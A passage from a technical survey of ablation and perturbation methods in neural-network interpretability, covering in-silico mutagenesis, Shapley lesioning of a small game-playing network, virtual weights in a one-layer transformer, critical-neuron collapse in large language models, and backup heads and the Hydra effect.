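Changing every letter one at a time can still miss letters that matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this with the saturated function from the two-head transformer described earlier. When both inputs equal 1, ISM assigns no effect to either. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input and divides the whole difference in output among the inputs. If the reference is two zeros, each input gets 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. DeepLIFT's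 scores depend on the choice of reference.

Similar predictions can have concentrated or dispersed causes in the input. *Global importance analysis* (2021) examined a network that predicts how strongly a protein called RBFOX1 binds to RNA. One sequence scored highly because it had a single perfect copy of the protein's motif. Another had no perfect copy but scored highly because it had several weaker binding sites.

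A response can also saturate at the bottom of its range. In *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) studied a seven-letter binding site for the protein AP-1. Almost any combination of two or more changes to the site reduced the network's prediction to near the background level. Once two letters have changed, further changes do little, so the letters' joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

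Seitz and colleagues generated 100,000 variants of each sequence, giving every letter a 10% chance of mutating, instead of changing one letter at a time. They fitted a simpler model in which each letter adds a fixed amount to a hidden total and a curve converts the total into a prediction. For one representative sequence, this model accounted for 86% of the variance in the network's predictions, while a model without the curve accounted for 58%. Much of the departure from simple addition therefore seems to come from one curve that applies to all the letters, rather than from separate interactions between letters.

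Testing pairs of changes would reveal the interaction in Shrikumar and colleagues' example. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) lists this method, called second-order ISM, among several ways to detect interactions. But a 1,000-letter sequence has about 4.5 million double changes, compared with 3,000 single ones. Testing pairs would also miss the interaction among three letters that can each substitute for the other two.

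ISM is exhaustive only for the input. It finds the letters that a prediction depends on, but not the components inside the network that use them.

### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games it could still start. They found groups of transistors that seemed necessary for particular games. But each transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call these the transistors for that game.

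Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran a similar test on a neural network and then removed elements in combination. The network has 19 neurons and 51 links and plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve neurons receive a compressed description of two screens, and six represent the possible actions. An evolutionary algorithm produced the wiring and the weights. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player.

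Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a link by stopping it from passing on any value, and lesioned a neuron by doing this to all of its links. Each lesioned network then played 8,192 games. Lesioning either of two input neurons, labelled −1 and −9, did the most damage, while lesioning most of the other neurons made almost no difference. The most damaging link lesion was to a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet lesioning neuron 0 did no harm, even though this removes the loop along with the neuron's ten other links.

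The explanation involves the link from input −4 to neuron 0, the neuron that represents doing nothing. Input −4 excites this neuron, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the network keeps choosing to do nothing. If the link from input −4 is also missing, there is no excitation for the loop to suppress.

| Loop on neuron 0 | Link from −4 to neuron 0 | Result |
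|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Removed | Intact | Mostly no action |
| Intact | Removed | Normal play |
| Removed | Removed | Normal play |

Suppose normal play counts as 1 and mostly doing nothing counts as 0. Removing the loop then has an effect of 1, removing the link from −4 has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 0. The interaction is −1, which means also removing the link repairs all the damage from removing the loop. Neuroscientists have seen similar recoveries in animals and call them the Sprague effect. If the rest of the network stays intact, the Shapley values in this simplified version are 0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for the link.

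Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values for the full network from 1,000 random orders, which involved about 70,000 combinations of lesions. The loop again had a large positive value. The link from −4 had a large negative one, although it had shown only minor importance in single lesions. To estimate the interaction within each of the 1,275 pairs of links, they then calculated the Shapley value of the two links treated as one unit and subtracted the value of each link when the other was missing. The sign of this measure is the reverse of the one above. The loop and the link from −4 had by far the strongest positive interaction. A handful of other pairs overlapped strongly, and most interactions were tiny. The interaction estimates are less reliable than the single-link values because they used only 100 random orders.

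Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that not every perturbation reveals causation. Removing the link from −4 has no effect, even though this link is the reason the network needs the loop. Removing neuron 0 has no effect either, because it removes both the problem and the remedy. A second measurement would not have exposed the error, because the single lesions that most reduced the score also tended to cause the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activities. The Shapley values had no such relationship with the changes in correlation.

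The Shapley ranking and the single-lesion ranking measure different things, however. The Shapley ranking puts neuron 0 first, although the intact network plays just as well without it, because its average includes networks with many other parts missing. A single lesion correctly shows that the intact network doesn't need neuron 0, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

Both methods showed that a few elements mattered much more than the rest. This may be partly because Fakhar and Hilgetag set the evolutionary algorithm that produced the network to be slightly more likely to remove links than to add them. They also studied only one network, which played fairly poorly. Still, lesioning every element one at a time gave misleading results even in a network this small.

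*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applied the same Shapley method to larger networks and found that training considerably affects how widely causes are spread. In handwritten-digit recognition networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 neurons with the largest contributions reduced accuracy to chance if training had included a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% if it had not.

The same work scored all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B by their contribution to simple arithmetic. Each layer of this language model has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The effect is therefore fairly concentrated among experts, but the experiment did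 not measure how it is spread among the thousands of neurons in each expert.

### Rewriting a one-layer transformer as virtual weights

The most detailed exhaustive study of a language model is *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. It has four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

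They calculated virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. They did not perturb the 2.9 million parameters directly, because a single parameter usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes its effect hard to interpret. For example, one virtual weight measures how much the current token "IN" raises the logit of the next token "E". They calculated it by multiplying the vector that represents "IN" in the residual stream by the vector that reads out the logit of "E".

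The units are the tokens, the 1,024 positions in the text, the output logits, and 4,096 transcoder features that stand in for the MLP block. A transcoder is a feature dictionary trained to predict a block's output from its input. Listing every connection separately gives six families of virtual weights.

| Family | What one virtual weight describes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | Effect of the current token or position on a logit | 21.0 million |
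| Tokens to features | Effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | Effect of a feature on a logit | 16.8 million |
| Attention to logits | Effect on a logit of a token or position that a head attends to | 83.9 million |
| Attention to features | Effect on a feature of a token or position that a head attends to | 83.9 million |
| Attention patterns | How strongly one token or position draws a head's attention to another | 104.9 million |

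The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The rewritten model's output exactly matches the original's if one adds back the transcoder's reconstruction error, the part of the MLP block's output that the features don't reproduce.

Training can't set all these weights independently. The 21 million weights from tokens to logits, for instance, all pass through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, so adjusting the parameters to improve one weight also alters many others. Some virtual weights are therefore by-products of this compression. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had already studied such weights in artificial networks where the intended connections were known.

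In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the trained model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, yet it would come first in a list of connections from "IN" ranked by size.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

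$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_p(a)\bigr].$$

Here $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, $p$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. For a weight that acts directly on the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

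where $s$ is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when token $j$ is almost impossible or almost certain. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. The second weight is a tenth of the size but, on that input, 25 times as effective.

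Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated, so it is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse. It is a more direct measure than effectiveness of whether a weight matters. Calculating it takes little compute for the three families that act directly on the logits, but a lot for the other three. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so measuring its average effect requires a large amount of text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens, and for some smaller sets.

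Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness varied over ten orders of magnitude and was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve. The median effectiveness was 1/10,000 of the maximum, while the median weight was about a third of the largest, so effects were far more concentrated than weight sizes. No gap separated effective weights from ineffective ones, so any cut-off for counting a weight as a cause would be arbitrary.

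Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and weights at the bottom had almost no effect on the loss. Ranking by effectiveness therefore brings many helpful weights to the top but can't remove all the harmful ones.

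### How many virtual weights matter

Turner and colleagues next removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats. The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats, an improvement of 4.94.

Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% of the weights preserve nearly 99% of the model's improvement over guessing, but they number about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, which is close to the original number of parameters, performance became much worse.

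The helpfulness sample gives another estimate. Of its 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. We can add up the positive values and calculate what proportion of the weights is needed to reach a given share of the total.

| Share of total positive helpfulness | Share of all weights needed | Approximate number | Compared with the original parameters |
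|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 times as many |
| 99% | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times as many |
| All | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 times as many |

The same data therefore look concentrated or dispersed depending on how much one wants to explain. Explaining 90% takes 2.43% of the weights, which is a small share but still 8 million connections, too many for anyone to read one by one. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 37 million weights, which are on average about a fiftieth as helpful as the first 8 million. The last 1% is spread over more than 110 million weights.

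About 40% of the sampled weights were harmful, but their total harm was only about a thirteenth of the total help. Counting harmful weights therefore greatly exaggerates how much interference affects the model's predictions.

The 2.43% figure, about 190 of the sampled weights, is less certain than its precision suggests. If a few of the 331 million weights matter far more than the rest, the sample could easily have missed them, and the true distribution would be more concentrated than the estimate.

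These totals also cover everything the model does, from completing chemical names to indenting code. A single prediction uses only a small fraction of the weights. In the family from tokens to logits, for example, only the 8,192 weights from the current token and the current position are active, out of 21 million. The 8 million weights that hold 90% of the helpfulness are therefore spread across many behaviours. A circuit for a task like IOI covers only that task, so its size isn't comparable with these figures.

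### Joint effects and the choice of units

Helpfulness and effectiveness both score one weight at a time, so they can miss weights that back each other up. The pruning experiment partly checks for this, because it removed many weights at once. If the least effective 45% had included many pairs of weights that backed each other up and mattered for prediction, removing all 149 million weights together should have raised the loss noticeably, and it did not. This reasoning doesn't extend to the more effective weights, because pruning them does raise the loss, and their separate effects may add up to more or less than their joint effect.

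Scaling up the sample's totals to the whole model gives about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. The separate effects therefore sum to a net 5.7 nats of help, reasonably close to the 4.94 nats by which the model improves on guessing. But interactions in opposite directions could cancel in this sum, and the sampling error is probably large.

Turner and colleagues found one clear case of cancellation. It involves a transcoder feature that becomes strongly active on newline characters, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions sum to a roughly constant amount. The feature depends on attention to detect code-like surroundings, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, keep it from becoming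 strongly active on them. The effectiveness and helpfulness scores pointed to these negative weights, while the raw sizes misleadingly suggested that the feature tracks position.

All the counts also depend on the units. The transcoder is imperfect, and some of its features respond to several unrelated things, as the four attention heads probably do too. Turner and colleagues did not score the transcoder's reconstruction error, so part of the MLP block's effect lies outside the 331 million weights. No one can remove a single virtual weight from the original model, because changing any of its parameters alters many virtual weights. A different set of units might need far fewer connections. If the model handles whole groups of tokens in the same way, one connection between two groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues doubt that scoring the current weights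 better would make the model much sparser, and they recommend looking for better units, which a later section covers.

It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to larger models. This transformer has only one layer and, unlike most language models, no normalisation steps, so a fixed set of virtual weights can describe it. Its loss was also still falling when training stopped. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. That suggests large models also contain many ineffective connections, but nobody has measured how helpful individual virtual weights are across a model of that size.

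## Ablating selected neurons and heads in large models

A large language model such as Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 2.4 million MLP neurons, has too many for researchers to test every combination. Researchers therefore usually rank the components by some score, ablate the ones at the top and measure the damage. Some experiments suggest that a model depends on a handful of components, while others suggest that it can do without most of them. The results depend heavily on how the experimenters chose the components, what they measured and what they compared the damage with.

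### Early experiments on image and translation networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers by setting their outputs to zero. A unit is either a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a pattern detector applied across the whole image. They scored each unit's selectivity, which is high if the unit responds mostly to one class of image. Selective units are the easiest to interpret, but selectivity poorly predicted the damage from ablation. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, where ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage.

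How well a network withstood ablation also depended on what it had learned. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on correct labels as the experimenters removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

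Later work showed that the result on selectivity depends on the outcome measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity did predict how much accuracy fell on the class most affected by its removal.

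Some drop in accuracy on the worst-affected of 365 classes is expected by chance, but the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the removed units detect. For example, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

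Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran a similar test on attention heads. They zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, one at a time. Only eight of these removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of the eight improved it. The largest loss from removing a single head was 0.53 points, compared with the intact model's score of 36.05.

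The other 88 heads were not necessarily useless. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% without noticeable harm. They could remove about 40% from BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. Many heads could therefore be removed individually but not together, as we would expect if they duplicated one another or each contributed a little.

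Some heads may be removable simply because they are idle on the input being tested. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that put it on the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information. The fact that such a head can be removed is not evidence that another head does the same job.

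### Critical neurons in 70-billion-parameter models

The most striking evidence for concentration comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They added random noise to a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, repeated this 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed neurons cumulatively from the top of the ranking until the model's perplexity on the passage (the exponential of the loss, where lower means better predictions) had risen at least tenfold.

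In the three largest models, this took three to seven neurons. The perplexities below are for a larger set of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

All three models then scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, factual questions, code and following instructions. Random guessing would have scored above zero on the multiple-choice tests, but the damaged Llama and DeepSeek models answered even simple questions with strings of backslashes, and the scoring rules accepted only answers in a recognisable form. The code benchmark, for instance, checked only whether the output looked like code. The seven zeros therefore reflect a single failure, the loss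 of coherent text, rather than seven separate losses of ability.

Qin and colleagues compared their sets with randomly chosen neurons, averaged over ten trials, and with the neurons that had the largest activations or gradients. Removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen in any of these ways raised perplexity much less. The critical neurons were mostly in the outer layers, in the matrix that writes an MLP block's output to the residual stream. In three small models, removing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons from either of the other two MLP matrices raised perplexity to no more than about 500. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which also reports that removing a few neurons causes collapse, adds controls for matrix type and weight size. Removing random neurons from the same type of matrix did far less damage, and removing neurons with unusually large weights did some damage but did not cause a complete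 collapse.

The critical neurons also interact very strongly. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The four separate increases in loss sum to 0.09 nats, while removing all four together increases loss by 11.4 nats, so nearly all of the joint effect is interaction. The four neurons are a natural example of an OR gate, because any one of them is almost enough to keep the model working.

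The size of the critical set varied across the 21 models. Raising Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity to only 101 required removing 45 neurons, and removing 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold. The fractions Qin and colleagues report also depend on an unusually broad count of neurons. They put the total for Qwen2.5-72B at 1.1 billion, of which three are critical, but the usual count for this model is the 2.4 million mentioned above.

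### Why general damage does not identify the cause of a behaviour

The critical neurons may be like a calculator's battery. Disconnecting the battery stops the calculator from adding, but the battery does not explain how the calculator adds or why 2 + 3 gives 5. To explain why a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another, we need components whose activity differs between the two questions and affects the answer.

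Language models do contain extreme values that differ little between inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention in many heads, such as the start-of-text marker above. Because massive activations lead to nearly constant internal values, they act much like extra model parameters. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), earlier work found that they do not form if the attention layers have explicit bias parameters that serve the same function.

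One such value can affect the whole network. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first MLP block's contribution at the first token in Llama 3 8B, and no layer then formed attention sinks. This would presumably affect every task, although the contribution isn't specific to any of them.

These works did not examine Qin and colleagues' neurons, so the link is only plausible. Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not numerical outliers, because the collapse was the same at three numerical precisions. This rules out rounding error as the explanation, but not unusually large activations. If the neurons are nearly constant, mean ablation would leave most of their contribution in place, and patching in their activations from another question would change little, but zeroing them would remove something that every later computation relies on.

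### Neurons selected for particular tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues used a selection method that favours differences between inputs. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), they studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron they calculated an attribution, an estimate of its contribution based on gradients:

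$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative problems, and $m$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron with the same activation on both problems scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on another task and replaced these neurons' activations with their values on that task's alternative problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

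The drop was 32.0 points within formal reasoning, 20.4 within language, 16.0 within physical reasoning and 7.9 within social reasoning. The social result was not statistically distinguishable from the effect on other domains. Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, which raises the overall average. If each domain had equal weight, the average drop would be 19.1 points.

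Han and colleagues compared these neurons with those for other domains, not with random ones. This is a better test of specificity, because the neurons for other domains also matter for something. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and question formats, which could explain some of the pattern. But when Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways, tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than any of the four measures predicted.

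These sets leave out some neurons that matter. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance within domains by 18.3 points, the top 1% by 29.0, and the top 5% by 43.0. The effect is concentrated, since ablating fifty times as many neurons did only 2.3 times the damage, but it had not levelled off by 5%. The damage to other domains rose from 2.0 points to 16.6. A stricter cut-off therefore gives a more specific set but misses more of the effect.

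The drops also depend on the replacement value. For the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the average falls in accuracy within each domain were:

| Domain | Value from the alternative problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the neurons' activations with values from the alternative problem steers the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing them with the mean mostly removes information. Most of the main reported effect therefore shows that these neurons can change the answer, but the model often still answers correctly without the information they carry.

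### Model family and size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how widely a behaviour is spread over a model's components depends more on the design of its attention layers than on its size. Researchers often assume that larger models spread a behaviour over more components. In the Pythia models, each attention head has its own key matrix, which helps determine where the head attends, and value matrix, which determines what information it copies. In the Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention, several heads share these two matrices. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, most damaging first, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage on three tasks: IOI, copying from a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

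| Model | IOI | Copying | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ on every task, and neither shows a consistent trend with size. (For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight ablations, but its table gives one.) The count also depends on the inputs. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the count for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4.

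Much of the difference between the families may come from what counts as one head. Ablating one "head" in Qwen2.5 removes a value matrix shared by six or seven heads, silencing them all. That is half of a layer's attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a sixteenth for one head in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer comparison would remove the same share of a layer in both families. The families also differ in training data and methods, so Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained with and without grouped query attention could isolate its effect.

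Some results also suggest general damage. In the two larger Qwen models, the most damaging ablations for IOI and for facts target the same shared matrix in the first layer. If removing half of the first layer's attention prevents a model from both tracking names and recalling capitals, this doesn't show that either mechanism is located there. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from the middle of the network, so it doesn't test whether ablating other parts of the first layer would do similar damage.

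Other evidence suggests that the proportion of dispensable heads can grow with model size. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) looked for heads whose removal improves CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It removed 31% of the heads in the smallest model and 40% in the largest.

### An error in ablating heads

An ablation can also fail to remove the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers at each token position. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix. Apart from a constant term, the result is

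$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h,$$

where $z_h$ holds the 64 numbers from head $h$ and $W_h$ is the part of the output matrix that applies to them. Ablating head $h$ should remove the term $W_h z_h$. The faulty code instead set 64 of the 768 entries of $o$ to zero. By this stage, the matrix has already mixed the heads together, so each entry contains something from all 12. The code therefore removed a small part of every head and left most of head $h$ in place. The mistake is easy to miss because the list has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication.

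Huang compared the faulty and corrected methods on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap, as we would expect from two unrelated rankings. Huang did not survey how many published results contain this error.

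### Floor and ceiling effects

An ablation can work as intended without changing accuracy. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them (a floor effect). On the copying task it scored 99.5%, close to the ceiling. An ablation that does a lot of damage can lower that score, but one that does less may leave the right word as the model's top prediction.

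Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Ablating the five most important heads one at a time lowered it by an average of 0.41 nats, to the equivalent of about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can easily still be the model's first choice.

### Matched random controls

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so the damage from ablating selected components is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) mean-ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical rule, and performance fell by 7.88%. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so nearly three quarters of the drop was not specific to the selected units.

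Huang chose the five heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half, because heads rank highest partly by luck. Huang then compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.03 nats, and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.05 nats. The selected heads had an effect of 0.41 nats, which no set in either group reached.

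These heads clearly mattered for copying, but it was less clear that they mattered more for copying than for other tasks. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct answers to the arithmetic problems, by about 0.27 nats. The difference of 0.14 nats between the tasks was larger than for most random sets, but not reliably so ($p = 0.078$), and it shrank to 0.06 ($p = 0.274$) in a repetition with more examples. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb many later computations. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads passed the specificity test.

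A control can also match the size of the disturbance. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of neurons it had selected for a particular language. As a control, it shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. Shifting the random neurons had about 1% of the effect, so the size of the shift cannot explain the damage.

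In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), Qin and colleagues found that ablating most random sets of neurons did little harm, but a few sets happened to include neurons that the network depended on heavily. The spread of the results kept growing as they drew more sets. If a network contains neurons like these, ten random trials could easily miss them, and would then make the damage from a selected set look more exceptional than it is.

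Ablations of large sets need careful interpretation because random sets of the same size can also have substantial effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a group of 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large to test whether it was responsible for copying repeated text. Random sets of 184 heads also had effects of 20% and 24%.

### What harm from an ablation shows

If ablating a set of components harms performance more than ablating matched controls, the network's normal performance on the tested inputs depends on something in that set. This holds only while the rest of the network is intact, and only for the replacement value used in the experiment. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, stress that such a result does not prove that the components are sufficient for the task, or that the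 researchers have found all the relevant ones.

Finding no harm from an ablation is weaker evidence than finding harm. In Llama-3.2-1B, each of the four critical neurons looks unimportant when ablated alone. In GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads that most clearly attend to earlier repetitions had an effect of only 3.6%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes this to compensation by other heads.

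The amount of harm also does not measure how much of the mechanism a set contains. If ten components form an AND gate, ablating one of them removes the behaviour just as ablating all ten would. Adding a hundred irrelevant neurons to the set would not change the result either. The damage can even exceed 100%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating Venkatesh's top head reduced the logit difference on IOI by 175%, because the model then gave the wrong name the higher logit, but that head need not contain most of the mechanism.

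To measure coverage, researchers must instead ablate everything outside the set, as in a faithfulness test. The three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B would fail such a test, because the model cannot answer questions with only those neurons intact.

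## Removing several components at once

Joint ablation removes several components in the same run, so it can expose causes that single ablations miss. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task when they ablated any single MLP block other than the first, but not when they ablated all the later blocks together. Single ablations alone would have suggested that eleven of the twelve blocks don't matter.

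Researchers also disagree about why behaviours survive joint ablation. The surviving components may be backups that take over when the main ones are missing. Or they may have been counteracting the main components all along, so that removing the main components also removes this opposing effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The IOI circuit has three name mover heads, which attend to the name that occurs once and copy it to the output. Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that now acted directly on the output, and chose the eight with the strongest influence as the backup name mover heads.

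Before the ablation, four of the eight heads closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A head's behaviour in the intact network therefore does not reliably predict what it will do once other heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that can cope with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation does not require dropout, because they found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it.

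They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to a logit through the residual stream, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

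To find out why, McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. Ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

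In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

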